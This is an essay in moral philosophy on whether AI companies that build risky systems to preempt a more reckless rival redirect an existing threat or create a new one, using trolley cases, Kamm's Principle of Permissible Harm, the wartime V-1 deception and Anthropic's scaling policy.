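# Redirecting an existing threat or creating a new one: the ethics of building AI to preempt a more reckless developer

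## The careful lab's argument and the rule it must satisfy

Some developers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) build it even though they believe it could cause a catastrophe as bad as human extinction. One reason they and their defenders give is that someone more reckless would otherwise build it first, so a company that takes the danger seriously protects the public by building it sooner.

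Whether this defence works depends partly on forecasting and partly on ethics. Consequentialists, who judge an act only by its results, need to know whether building makes a catastrophe less likely. Non-consequentialists also care how someone brings about the result. Many of them would let a person turn a runaway trolley away from five people and towards one, but would forbid launching a second trolley that stops the first and kills one person on the way, although the death toll is the same. For them, the defence depends on whether building the AI is more like the first act or the second.

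### The argument in premises

Here, the careful lab is the developer whose system is less likely to cause catastrophe, and the reckless rival is the developer it hopes to displace. The careful lab's argument is as follows.

1. The reckless rival will build a dangerous AI system if nobody gets in its way.
2. The careful lab's system would be less dangerous than the rival's.
3. If the careful lab builds its system, it will displace the rival's: the rival will not build its system, or will not release it, or few people will use it.
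4. Therefore the careful lab diverts a danger that already exists rather than creating one.

Premises 1 to 3 are predictions, and any of them could be false. The argument depends on premise 3 more than its defenders tend to recognize, as some invented figures show. Suppose the rival's system has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe and the careful lab's has a 5% chance. If the careful lab displaces the rival, the danger falls from 20% to 5%. If it doesn't, both systems exist, and the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe rises to 24%, assuming the two risks are independent. On these figures, building reduces the danger only if the careful lab's chance of displacing the rival is above about 21%. This calculation leaves out any effect that a new competitor has on the rival's speed or care.

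Even if all three predictions are right, they show only that the total risk goes down. The conclusion in line 4 is about what the careful lab does to lower it, and the lab could lower the total while creating a new danger of its own. Anyone who accepts moral constraints has to consider how the lab lowers the risk, even though a consequentialist can ignore it.

### Constraints, and why preventing a greater harm does not normally excuse breaking one

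A constraint is a moral rule that forbids harming people in certain ways, even to prevent greater harm. The standard illustration is Transplant, a case that the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson made famous. A surgeon has five patients who will die without new organs. A healthy young man with the right blood type comes in for a check-up, and he does not want to be a donor. The surgeon could kill him and use his organs to save all five. Most people think the surgeon must not do it, even though one death is a better outcome than five.

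Most people who object to the surgeon's operation also object to it when the five are dying because another doctor has poisoned them. In that case, there will be five killings if the surgeon does nothing and one if the surgeon takes the young man's organs, so a rule meant to minimise killings would direct the surgeon to operate. The objection therefore cannot rest only on the difference between killing and letting die. It relies on an agent-relative rule, which tells each agent not to kill rather than to minimise how often anyone kills. The poisoning case is also the closer parallel to AI, because the careful lab proposes to prevent something that somebody else would do.

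Agent-relative rules can seem paradoxical. Robert Nozick, who named them "side constraints" in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), saw that it can look irrational to object so strongly to killing and then refuse the one killing that would prevent five. Defenders reply that the rule describes what each person may demand of every other. It doesn't measure how bad killings are, so it doesn't give anyone a quantity to minimise. The young man can demand that the surgeon not cut him open. If the poisoner's crimes entitled the surgeon to do so, one stranger's wrongdoing would strip the young man of his protection against everybody else. Consequentialists tend to think this restates the intuition without giving a reason for it, and the dispute is still open.

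The word "normally" matters here because many non-consequentialists allow a constraint to give way when the harm averted is large enough, and human extinction is about as large as harms get. A defender of the careful lab could appeal to that exception, conceding that the lab does something to people that it would ordinarily have no right to do. The four-line argument is more ambitious. If a developer really does divert an existing danger, it may need no exception, because on the common view of the trolley case, turning a threat aside does not break the constraint.

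Transplant also differs from the AI case because the surgeon needs the young man's body, whereas the careful lab doesn't need anyone to die and would prefer that nobody did. So Transplant illustrates what a constraint is without showing that the lab violates one. The lab violates the constraint only if the constraint also covers deaths that an agent foresees or risks but has no use for, and non-consequentialists disagree about when it does.

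### Why a risk of death can count

The careful lab does not expect to kill anyone, but it exposes people to some chance of dying. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) illustrates this with a taxi driver who offers to jump the gap in an opening drawbridge. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would decline. If the driver jumped without asking and landed safely, the passengers would still have a serious complaint. Since no harm followed, it would concern what the driver did to them.

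Another reason not to limit constraints to certain death is that the surgeon in Transplant could then escape the rule by choosing an operation that the young man had a one in ten chance of surviving. Nothing about the objection to killing him suggests that this chance would remove it.

A constraint against imposing any risk at all would forbid driving, and probably crossing the street. Häggström accepts this and says he would not object to a manoeuvre with a one in 10<sup>30</sup> chance of killing him. Consent alone cannot separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones either. If every affected person had a veto, no large engineering project could go ahead, so Häggström asks instead for democratic consent from a well-informed public, which AI developers do not have.

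It is hard to say how large a risk must be before a constraint forbids imposing it, but the argument about the careful lab does not depend on a precise answer, because the people who make it do not claim that the risk is negligible. Häggström cites a 2023 interview in which Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, put the risk of things going catastrophically wrong at 10 to 25 percent. If constraints ever forbid imposing a risk of harm that is not certain, a risk of that size, imposed on people who have not agreed to it, is a good candidate.

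### Who has made the argument

The reasoning is at least as old as OpenAI. In May 2015 Sam Altman, who now runs the company, wrote to Elon Musk that he thought almost certainly no one could stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he added, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. This is a strong form of premise 1, with Google as the rival. Altman, Musk and others founded OpenAI that December.

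Others have since reasoned in much the same way about OpenAI. According to Häggström, the founders of DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory, set out to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) for everyone's benefit. Distrust of DeepMind then helped to produce OpenAI, and distrust of OpenAI produced first Anthropic and later Musk's company xAI. Each newcomer added a competitor without removing the company its founders distrusted. This is hardly encouraging for premise 3, but it does not refute it, since nobody knows how the older companies would have behaved without the competition. Häggström thinks "if we don't do it, then someone else will" explains the companies' behaviour but does not excuse it. Combined with commercial incentives, he thinks, it amounts to always defecting in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both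 end up worse off if both do so.

Anthropic has explained its reasons at greater length than most. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that not building the technology either deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". The second possibility contains the careful lab's argument that somebody will have powerful AI and that the alternative to a company like his is worse.

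In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) described Anthropic's founding idea as a "Race to the Top". The idea was that by building carefully, publishing its safety methods and attracting staff who care about them, the company would push its competitors to match it, making the overall risk lower than if Anthropic did not exist. For example, he tells recruits who chose Anthropic for a responsible practice to let the companies they turned down know that this was the reason, and he reports that those companies then take more interest in the practice. He says the "Race to the Top" does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others can build unsafe AI.

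The claim here is that the company improves its rivals rather than displaces them, so it does not need premise 3 as stated above. It depends instead on the prediction that a company's example changes what its competitors do, and the essay's evidence for this is the testimony of the chief executive whose strategy is in question. Amodei also admits that the approach works better for the company in the lead, but that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

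### What Anthropic's policy commits it to

The argument has also entered corporate policy. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, reports that in the first version, of September 2023, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped that unconditional promise.

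In the new introduction, Anthropic described a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the more careful companies could no longer do useful work on safety. Anthropic added that this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for, so Premise 1 is a forecast in the policy. The accompanying announcement (Anthropic, 2026) gave further reasons for the change: tests of dangerous capabilities had proved ambiguous, the political climate had turned against regulation, and a single company might be unable to implement the strictest safeguards. Those reasons explain why the old promise was hard to keep, but the claim that resembles the careful lab's argument is that keeping it alone might make the world less safe.

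Anthropic's policy commits it to delaying development and deployment, as far as necessary, in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model (roughly, one that could double the pace of AI progress) and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make a strong argument of that kind, and it must match or exceed their precautions. Premise 1 is false in both situations, because either no rival is close behind or the rivals are not reckless. The policy contains no commitment to delay when a reckless rival is close behind, which is the situation the careful lab's argument describes.

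That does not oblige the company to continue. In April 2026 it added a statement that it remained free to pause in other circumstances, which Anthropic (2026) described as a clarification rather than a substantive change. By July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) said the company "would strongly consider" pausing in such circumstances. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Scripps News, 2026) reported that on 30 November Amodei announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models and a six-week delay to early training of the next one, while saying that no particular safety problem had prompted the delay.

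Version 3.0 also names the comparison with rivals a "marginal risk analysis", meaning an argument that the risks from Anthropic's systems are relatively lower given "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". If the company relies on such an analysis when the risk across the industry is high, it must publish what it knows about competitors' capabilities and safeguards. If the analysis plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps to oversee the company, must both approve. These are real procedural checks, but comparing levels of risk answers only the consequentialist's question. It doesn't settle whether the company may impose its own share of the risk on people who have not accepted it.

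### Carlsmith's claim

In November 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, speaking only for himself, explained publicly why he was joining Anthropic to help design the character of its Claude models. He wrote that advanced AI has a double-digit percentage chance of destroying the entire future of the human species, and that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on everyone alive. In his view, the medical and economic benefits of advanced AI do not currently justify anyone, including Anthropic, in developing superintelligence. He concluded that the only viable justifications appeal to the possibility that someone else will develop it anyway.

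Carlsmith's claim sets a necessary condition, so an appeal to what others will do can still fail. He gives the example of someone who argues that other people will build it and who wants to be part of the action. He also does not think the race is acceptable as it stands. In a wiser and better coordinated world, he wrote, nobody would let any of these companies proceed on present knowledge. He nevertheless doubts that Anthropic should shut down on its own, partly because some rivals would not join a coordinated halt. He also thinks the company probably does more good than harm, largely in the ways Amodei describes: safety research, better industry norms, and support for the right regulation.

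If Carlsmith is right, the careful lab has very little justification apart from its rival's recklessness. Without the rival, it would be exposing billions of people to a serious risk of death for benefits that, in his view, do not warrant it. Even with a rival, the lab has to explain why another party's recklessness should change what it may do. In the poisoning version of Transplant, for example, the other doctor's crimes do not permit the surgeon to kill.

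### Three possible verdicts

The careful lab claims that, unlike the surgeon, it is redirecting a threat, which means changing the course of an existing danger so that it strikes elsewhere or does less harm. If that is accurate and premises 1 to 3 hold, many non-consequentialists will have the same reason to permit the lab's conduct as they have to permit turning the trolley.

A critic will say that the lab creates a new threat, one that would not exist without its act, even if it does so to stop another. Its system is a separate machine with its own ways of going wrong. On this reading, a non-consequentialist who forbids the second trolley has a reason to forbid the lab's system too, and the fall in total risk will not be enough to answer the objection.

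The case may also fit neither description. The rival's system may not exist yet, a competitor can lose a market without anyone interfering with its product, and the people the careful lab endangers may be the same people it hopes to protect. If so, resemblance to either trolley case cannot settle the question alone, and both the lab's defenders and its critics will have to argue from whatever makes redirecting a threat more acceptable than creating one.

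## Deflecting a threat compared with launching a new one

### Foot's tram driver and the hospital gas

The trolley cases come from Philippa Foot's *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967). Foot described the driver of a runaway tram who can only choose between two tracks, one with five workmen on it and the other with one. The tram will kill whoever is on the track he takes. Foot thought it obvious that he should steer towards the one. She compared him with a judge who can stop a mob from killing five hostages only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. In both cases one person dies instead of five, but most people are appalled by the idea of framing the innocent man.

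Catholic moralists explain the difference with the doctrine of double effect, which says that a person may sometimes bring about a harm he foresees even though it would be wrong to aim at that harm as an end or as a means. The judge needs the innocent man to die, but if the man on the track survived by clinging to the tunnel wall as the tram passed, the driver would have no reason to kill him.

Foot had once found the arguments for this doctrine conclusive, but a hospital case helped persuade her that the explanation lay elsewhere. Doctors can save five patients by making a gas, but this will release lethal fumes into the room of another patient, whom they cannot move. His death would do nothing to help the five, so the doctors would foresee it without intending it, just as the driver does. Foot thought they still should not make the gas, which would mean that saving more people does not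 always excuse unintended harm. She expected the dead man's relatives to win if they sued the hospital.

The gas case does not refute every version of the doctrine. Its supporters never held that all unintended harm is permissible, as Foot noted with the example of merchants who knowingly sell poisonous cooking oil to earn a living. They can still maintain that intended harm is harder to justify than harm that is merely foreseen. But the careful lab cannot defend itself just by saying that it wants nobody to die, because the doctors could say the same.

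Foot's own explanation distinguishes duties not to injure people (negative duties) from duties to help them (positive duties). The driver will injure somebody whichever way he steers, so he should do the least injury he can. If the doctors don't make the gas, they injure nobody but fail to help five people. The duty not to injure is normally stricter than the duty to help, so they may not kill one patient to save the five.

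Foot applied the same reasoning to threats by wrongdoers. If a tyrant will torture five people unless we torture one, we may refuse, because our duty not to injure people is stricter than our duty to stop others from injuring them. The careful lab also proposes to impose a danger so that somebody else will not impose a worse one, although no rival is trying to extort anything from it. But Foot said she was not arguing that we may never injure one person to help others "whatever the balance of good and evil", and she thought it might matter whether the victim was uninvolved in the threatened disaster.

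### Two presidents and two bombs

Foot's explanation has trouble with a pair of cases in Thomson's *Killing, Letting Die, and the Trolley Problem* (1976). Two American presidents, Harry and Irving, each learn that the Russians have launched an atomic bomb at New York. Harry can press a button that deflects the bomb, but only to Worcester, a much smaller city in Massachusetts. Irving cannot deflect the bomb. He can stop it only by pressing a button that drops an American bomb on Worcester, because the blast will also destroy the Russian bomb.

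If either president acts, everyone in Worcester dies and New York survives. Thomson still judged that Harry may press his button and Irving may not.

This difference is hard to explain with the distinctions Foot discussed. Each president lets the people of New York die if he does nothing and kills the people of Worcester if he acts, so negative and positive duties conflict in the same way for both. Neither president wants anyone in Worcester to die, and either plan would work just as well if the city were empty. The plans differ in where the danger to Worcester comes from. Harry redirects a bomb that was already going to kill people, whereas Irving launches another that would otherwise have killed no one. Launching a second trolley to stop the first resembles Irving's choice.

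Thomson's explanation in her 1976 paper was that someone may change how an existing danger falls on people by doing something to the danger, but not by doing something to a person. Nine years later, she wrote in a footnote that she had been "blundering around in the dark" in that paper, although she still thought students of the problem might find some of its cases useful.

### Thomson's two conditions

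In *The Trolley Problem*, Thomson (1985) began from a version of Foot's case in which the driver has fainted and a bystander can throw a switch. If the bystander does nothing, he lets the five die but does not kill them, so Foot's reasoning suggests that he must leave the switch alone. Thomson thought he was permitted to throw it. She later withdrew this judgment, but Lillehammer reports in a more recent essay collection, also titled *The Trolley Problem*, that contributors such as William FitzPatrick and Frances Kamm still accept it.

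Her explanation of why the bystander may act has two conditions:

1. He saves the five by making something that already threatens them threaten one person instead.
2. The means by which he does this do not themselves infringe a stringent right of that person's.

Thomson illustrated the requirement that the threat already exist with two variations on the hospital case. In the first, a ceiling is about to fall on five convalescent patients. The staff can hold it up by pumping a support mechanism, but this will release lethal fumes into the room of a sixth patient. In the second, a heating system next door is already sending lethal fumes towards the room of five, and the staff can deflect them into the room of one. Thomson judged that the staff may deflect the fumes but may not pump the support. If the staff act, one patient dies of fumes in either case, but in the first there would be no fumes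 unless the staff released them.

Thomson called the permission to deflect a threat a "distributive exemption", because it lets people improve the distribution of a harm that will occur whatever they do. She was unsure why morality should contain such an exemption, but she defended it as plausible and consistent with people's judgments about which acts are permissible. Anyone who defends the careful lab by appeal to redirecting therefore relies on a principle that Thomson found easier to apply to cases than to explain.

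The condition about rights is meant to deal with a different case, in which someone stops the trolley by shoving a heavy man off a footbridge into its path. This also makes the trolley threaten one person instead of five, but pushing someone off a bridge infringes a stringent right of his even if he lands unhurt. Thomson thought that turning the trolley would not wrong the man on the side track if it somehow missed him.

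Some rights are too weak to make turning the trolley wrong. Most people think the bystander may still turn it if he has to borrow the one man's nail file to work the switch. Thomson was more surprised by the disagreement about another case, in which a mayor invites convalescents to picnic on a disused track and guarantees that no trolley will ever come down it. One convalescent accepts. Thomson was sure that the mayor may not turn the trolley onto that person, but some of the people she asked thought that he may.

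It is less clear how this condition applies when an agent imposes a risk. Häggström's taxi passengers would have a complaint about the drawbridge jump even if they landed safely. In Lillehammer's collection, Dana Nelkin and Samuel Rickless similarly argue that imposing a risk is itself a kind of harm, and that innocent people have a defeasible right against it. If they are correct, turning the trolley infringes the one man's right even if the trolley misses him, and Thomson would have to explain why this infringement doesn't rule out turning it.

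Thomson thought that the bystander may turn the trolley but probably still wrongs the man on the side track, because the man never volunteered his life to save the others. Similarly, even if a developer really was redirecting a danger, it might still owe something to the people it endangered.

### What makes it the same threat

The condition about existing threats is useful only if we can tell whether a danger is still the same one after somebody has interfered with it. Thomson raised this problem and said it was a mistake to look for precision. She thought it would be enough if the cases where we hesitate to say "same threat" were also cases where we hesitate to call the act permissible.

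Her clear cases suggest that the physical object or substance matters more than the type of harm in deciding whether a threat is new. A trolley on the side track is still the trolley that was heading for the five. Irving's bomb is a different bomb from the Russian one, although both threaten people with an atomic blast. By the same reasoning, two AI systems can be separate threats even if both might cause the same sort of catastrophe.

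A defender of the lab might define the threat more broadly, as the reckless rival rather than any particular system. Thomson considered a similar argument in a case where a villain says he will make a ceiling fall on five people unless we send lethal fumes into a room with one person in it. We could regard the villain himself as the threat to the five, she wrote, but sending the fumes would not make *him* threaten the one. She did not think it mattered that the danger came from a person, since if a villain has already started a trolley towards five people, we may deflect it as we could any other trolley. The test is whether the thing that ends up endangering the one is the thing that endangered the five. On this test, calling the rival the threat does not help the lab if the lab's own system causes the harm.

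The test handles some hypothetical cases badly. Suppose an interceptor breaks up a bomb on its way to New York and the wreckage kills a woman in Worcester. She seems to have died from the original threat if the fragment that hit her came from the bomb, and from a new one if it came from the interceptor. But it would be strange if the permissibility of firing the interceptor depended on which piece of metal hit her.

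### Fischer's objection

In 1992 the philosopher John Martin Fischer, partly in work with Mark Ravizza, argued that the principles used to separate trolley cases can distinguish between acts that do not differ morally. In his best-known example, a trolley is heading towards five people, and a heavy man is standing on a bridge over the track. Pressing a button raises a ramp that sends the trolley onto the bridge, where it kills the man instead of the five.

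Thomson's conditions seem to permit pressing the button, because doing so makes an existing threat endanger one person rather than five, and raising a ramp does not in itself infringe anyone's rights. They forbid pushing the man off the bridge. Fischer could not see why it should matter so much whether the agent sends the trolley to the man or pushes the man into the trolley's path.

Thomson's defenders could accept both verdicts and insist that laying hands on someone is a distinct wrong. They could also decide that raising the ramp is as bad as pushing, but they would need a narrower permission than Thomson's, because redirecting an existing threat onto fewer people would no longer be enough to make an act permissible. Or they could conclude that both acts are permissible, though few of them want to. People disagree about which option to take because they are most confident in different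 judgments.

Fischer's example contrasts moving a threat with moving a victim, while the careful lab needs a slightly different distinction, between redirecting a threat and creating one. But a sceptic can press the same objection against Thomson's two presidents. In both cases the same kind of weapon destroys the same city for the same purpose, and it may seem arbitrary that one bomb was already in the air. The sceptic must still decide whether both presidents may act or neither may. The lab has no need to show that it is redirecting a threat if both may act, and showing it would not help if neither may.

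### What people judge in experiments

Psychologists have tested some of these judgments on people who are not philosophers. In *Universal Moral Grammar* (2007), John Mikhail reported that 90 percent of a diverse group of subjects thought it permissible to divert the trolley and 92 percent thought it wrong to carry out the transplant. The surgeon in Transplant creates a new danger for his victim but also uses the victim's body, so the result doesn't show which of these features people object to.

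Michael Waldmann and Jörn Dieterich's *Throwing a Bomb on a Person Versus Throwing a Person on a Bomb* (2007) reports two experiments that compared interventions on the thing that causes the harm, such as the trolley, with interventions on the potential victim. People were more willing to accept the sacrifice of a smaller number when the intervention redirected the harmful thing. Waldmann and Dieterich called this effect "intervention myopia" and proposed that people concentrate on whatever the agent acts on and pay less attention to everyone else.

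This finding suggests that the difference between moving a threat and moving a person influences ordinary judgment, as Thomson supposed. But if that influence comes from where people direct their attention, Fischer has some reason to say that the judgments reflect nothing morally important.

A much larger later study, *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries by 70,000 participants* (Awad et al., 2020), presented three cases: the ordinary switch, the footbridge, and a looped track on which the trolley would return to the five if the one man's body did not stop it. Averaged across countries, 81 percent accepted the sacrifice at the switch, 72 percent on the loop and 51 percent at the footbridge. The order was the same in every country, although the size of the gaps varied. The loop redirects the same trolley but makes the man's death necessary to the rescue, so the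 drop from 81 to 72 percent suggests that people care somewhat about using a victim, even when the threat already exists. Natalie Gold reviewed cross-cultural research on trolley cases for Lillehammer's collection and found limited evidence and mixed results, with some support for real cultural differences.

Bence Bago and colleagues (2022), in *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, repeated earlier American experiments in 45 countries and found that people in every cultural region object more to a sacrifice when the agent uses physical force on the victim. This may explain much of the reaction to the footbridge case, but not why anyone would distinguish between Harry and Irving, since both only press a button.

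None of these comparisons varies only whether a threat is deflected or newly launched, which is the comparison that matters most for the careful lab. The evidence for a moral difference between the two is mainly the judgments of Thomson and other philosophers about such cases, and whether readers agree with them.

### The V-1 deception

During the Second World War, the British government had to decide whether to redirect a real threat. In *A Rights-Based Perspective on Permissible Harm*, Burri (2015) reconstructed the decision from official archives. In June 1944 Germany began firing V-1 flying bombs at London. Their guidance was inaccurate, so German engineers asked their spies in London to report where the bombs were landing. Many of those spies were by then British double agents.

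The British assumed that the target was Charing Cross, in central London. A few days into the attacks, they calculated that the bombs' mean point of impact was in Dulwich, about four miles to the south-east. Sir Samuel Findlater Stewart, chairman of the Home Defence Executive, proposed that the double agents report real explosions, selected to make it look as though the bombs were flying too far. The Germans would then shorten the range, and the bombs would fall further south-east, where fewer people lived. Officials estimated in August that moving the point of impact another six miles in that direction would prevent 1,600 deaths a month, while moving it to Charing Cross would cause 500 more.

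The Chiefs of Staff approved the plan provisionally, but the War Cabinet, meeting without Churchill on 28 July, rejected it. Ministers did not think it was the government's place to authorise action that would expose parts of South London to heavier bombing, and they told the deception staff to confuse the enemy instead. Stewart replied that this would not work, because the Germans would infer some point of impact from whatever the agents told them. He suggested keeping the point of impact at Dulwich. On 15 August, with Churchill present, the cabinet agreed that the agents should keep the aim from shifting north-west and could, within limits, encourage the Germans to believe that they did not need to lengthen the range. The V-1s' overall point of impact ended up in Beckenham, eight miles from Charing Cross. Burri takes this as a sign that the deception staff pursued Stewart's original plan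 anyway.

Stewart's plan seems to satisfy Thomson's conditions. Under it, the same German bombing campaign would kill fewer people, and deceiving the German controllers did not in itself infringe any right of the people of Beckenham. Bombs not yet launched may not have been an existing threat, but the campaign was well under way. The British also launched no flying bombs themselves, whereas the careful lab would add an AI system of its own.

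Philosophers disagree about why the ministers objected. According to a memoir by the intelligence officer Sefton Delmer, the Home Secretary, Herbert Morrison, asked who they were to act as God. Jonathan Glover, writing in 1977, took Morrison to believe that doing harm is more presumptuous than letting it happen, and thought him mistaken. Fischer and Ravizza suggested that the doctrine of double effect could explain the disagreement, since people might dispute whether the deaths in South London were a means to the plan's goal or a side effect.

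Burri rejects both readings. The bombs were falling short of central London, and every option that ministers seriously considered involved telling the double agents what to report. These philosophers had wrongly assumed that the bombs were already hitting central London and that the government could either leave them alone or divert them. Even as Glover described the choice, she compares it to having to press one of two buttons, one that keeps a trolley on course for five people and one that sends it towards one. The plan also did not require the government to aim at anyone's death, because the agents would report explosions that had already happened.

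In her view, the better objection is about equality. A government owes all its citizens equal protection. The anti-aircraft guns, fighters and barrage balloons in the countryside of south-east England also put some people in more danger so that others would face less, but they spread the burden to people who remained much safer than Londoners. Stewart's plan gave one group the worst of the attack for the benefit of everyone else. Holding the aim at Dulwich would also have treated people unequally, but it would not have made anyone worse off than if the double agents had stopped reporting. Burri, following Kamm, thinks this counts in favour of holding the aim there.

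In *Why moral theorizing needs real cases*, Burri (2020) concluded that the ministers had moral reason for their qualms but that redirecting the bombs could still have been part of the best response. In her thesis, she argued that redirecting them had to come with a credible commitment to end the attacks quickly. Otherwise, once the centre of London was safer, the government might stop treating the bombs as urgent, and the people living under the new flight path would then have been sacrificed for everyone else.

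## Kamm's principle: when a rescue may cause harm

Thomson's explanation permits someone to move an existing danger from many people to fewer. Kamm (2013), in *Who Turned the Trolley?*, argued that this is only one of several permissible ways to save people when doing so harms others. If she is right, the careful lab might be able to defend creating a new threat, but it would have to show that the harm comes about in one of the ways she allows.

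### Moving the people instead of the trolley

In Kamm's main example, nobody can redirect the trolley. The five people in its path are sitting on a large turntable, or lazy Susan, which a bystander can turn to move them to safety. Their arrival there makes nearby rocks fall and kill somebody else. Kamm thinks it is permissible to turn the table.

Thomson's first condition does not cover this case. The trolley never threatens the one, and the rocks threatened nobody until the five arrived, so the bystander has created a new threat, as Irving would have done by dropping his bomb on Worcester. But swinging the table seems much more like turning a trolley than dropping a bomb.

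In another version, the turning table pushes a person at its edge into the trolley. The same trolley then kills one person instead of five, although nobody has changed its course. Otsuka (2008), in *Double Effect, Triple Effect and the Trolley Problem*, considers a broader rule that would fit this version, under which someone may kill one person by making whatever threatens the five threaten him instead. Otsuka rejects the rule because it would also permit dropping a man from a bridge into the trolley's path. He quotes Kamm's 1996 conclusion that redirection is "not morally crucial to redirection cases".

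### The noncausal flip side

Kamm's alternative depends on how the rescue is related to whatever causes the harm. When a bystander turns the trolley away from the five and nothing else threatens them, Kamm thinks their being safe consists in the trolley's moving away, rather than being caused by it, just as a room's being empty consists in everyone having left it. She calls their safety the "noncausal flip side" of the trolley's movement.

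Saving the five is worth a life only if they go on living for a while. But the flip side of the trolley's moving away is, strictly speaking, only the first instant of their safety, as Kamm acknowledged in response to comments from the philosopher Derek Parfit. She counts that instant as a component of the greater good. A person may turn the trolley only if they have good reason to think that the five will live long enough to justify the death.

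In *Off Her Trolley?*, a consequentialist's critique of Kamm, Norcross (2008) points out that on some widely held theories of causation, turning the trolley simply causes the five to be safe. He also thinks her claim relies on a guarantee that the trolley won't come back. If such a guarantee is enough, we could imagine a machine that, once started, is certain to remove a healthy man's organs and transplant them into five patients. Norcross asks why the removal of the organs would not be the flip side of the patients' recovery.

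Kamm's defenders can reply that the patients are still dying when the machine removes the organs. Something else has to happen before they recover, even if it is certain to, whereas the people on the track are safe once the trolley has gone. That seems to be a real difference, but it is less clear why it should matter morally.

### The principle in its parts

Kamm's Principle of Permissible Harm (PPH) is about serious harm to innocent people who threaten nobody. It uses the term "mere means" for something that causes a good outcome without being part of it. In the rough form she gave in 2013, it has four parts:

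1. An act is permissible if the greater good, or a component of it, causes the lesser harm.
2. An act is permissible if the lesser harm comes from a means that has the greater good, or a component of it, as its noncausal flip side.
3. An act is impermissible if a mere means to the greater good directly causes the lesser harm.
4. An act is impermissible if a mere means causes the lesser harm and that harm is itself a mere means to the greater good.

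The table applies these to six cases. In each of them five people live and one dies.

| Case | What kills the one person | How it relates to the rescue | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trolley | The trolley, as it moves away from the five | The five's safety is the flip side of its moving away | Permissible |
| Lazy Susan | Rocks that fall when the five reach the safe place | The five's being safe makes the rocks fall | Permissible |
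| Two Trolleys | A second trolley, on its way to hit the first | The second trolley causes the first to move away | Impermissible |
| Bomb | A piece of a bomb that someone sets off to stop the trolley | The explosion causes the trolley to stop | Impermissible |
| Gas | Fumes from a gas that doctors need to treat the five | The gas causes the five to recover | Impermissible |
| Topple | The trolley, after a device drops a man from a bridge in front of it | The man's body stops the trolley, so the harm to him is a means | Impermissible |

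Most writers have concentrated on the contrast between turning the trolley and pushing a man in front of it. Kamm puts more weight on the contrast between Trolley and Foot's Gas case, because the victim's death is of no use to anyone in either case. Foot compared harms that serve a rescue with harms that are side effects of the means of rescue. According to Kamm, Foot overlooked harms that are side effects of people already being safe, as in Lazy Susan, and harms that are side effects of a means that is not a mere cause of their safety, as in Trolley.

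### Two Trolleys, step by step

Critics compare the careful lab's situation to a case called Two Trolleys. A trolley is heading for five people, and a second trolley is running on another track, where it will harm nobody. A bystander can redirect the second trolley so that it hits the first and pushes it away from the five, but the second trolley will kill someone on the way. Kamm thinks the bystander is not permitted to do this.

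Suppose he does. The second trolley runs over one person and then hits the first, making it move away from the five. Since nothing else threatens them, the first trolley's moving away constitutes their being safe, as it does in the ordinary case.

The cases differ in what kills the one person. In the ordinary case, the trolley moving away from the five kills the person, and the five's safety consists in that movement. In Two Trolleys, the second trolley kills the person. It never threatened the five, so its movement cannot be the flip side of their safety. Its movement is a mere means of making the first trolley move, and it directly kills someone.

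Several other distinctions fail to separate the two cases. In both, the bystander turns a trolley, touches nobody and, like Harry and Irving, does not need the death. The second trolley was already running, so the objection does not depend on the bystander bringing a new object into the world. The objection is that he makes a harmless trolley dangerous because he needs it as a tool.

Kamm also uses the case to reply to Thomson. After Thomson withdrew her view that a bystander may turn the trolley, she had to explain why so many people think he may. She suggested that turning a trolley seems to them a less drastic assault than pushing a man off a bridge. Kamm answers that, if so, people should also accept turning the second trolley into the first. She doubts that they would, but she offers no survey evidence for this prediction.

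One variation is awkward for Kamm. Suppose the second trolley hits nobody on the way, but the first trolley, once knocked aside, kills a man on another track. The PPH seems to permit this, since the man dies because the first trolley moves away from the five. Yet in both cases the bystander uses the same tool for the same purpose, and one person dies. The wreckage of the intercepted bomb raised the same doubt about Thomson's test, although Kamm does at least give a reason for distinguishing the cases as she does.

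Kamm thinks the way a harm comes about matters even when a rescue does not produce a greater good. Someone in a trolley's path may jump to safety even though his landing will start a rockslide that kills five others, and he may hold up a shield that deflects the trolley towards them. But he may not save himself by setting off a bomb that will kill them or by toppling them into the trolley's path. She concludes that the principle has two components. The first distinguishes between ways of causing harm and applies even to people who are saving themselves. The second requires the good to outweigh the harm, and an impartial bystander must meet it as well as the first.

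### Harm through something already in the environment

Kamm allows an exception to the third part of the principle. In Foot's case the gas itself kills the patient next door. Suppose instead that the gas is harmless, but spraying it changes the air currents, which carry deadly germs to another patient when the germs would otherwise have stayed where they were. Kamm thinks the doctors may use this gas, even if they know what will happen. Similarly, she says it is perhaps permissible to send in the second trolley if it hits nobody but its movement makes rocks fall on someone.

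This is why the principle forbids a mere means from causing harm "directly". Suppose someone builds a contraption that saves five people but kills a bystander. For Kamm, the contraption kills him directly even if it does so through a long series of levers. It kills him indirectly if it disturbs something that was in the environment independently of the rescue, and that thing kills him.

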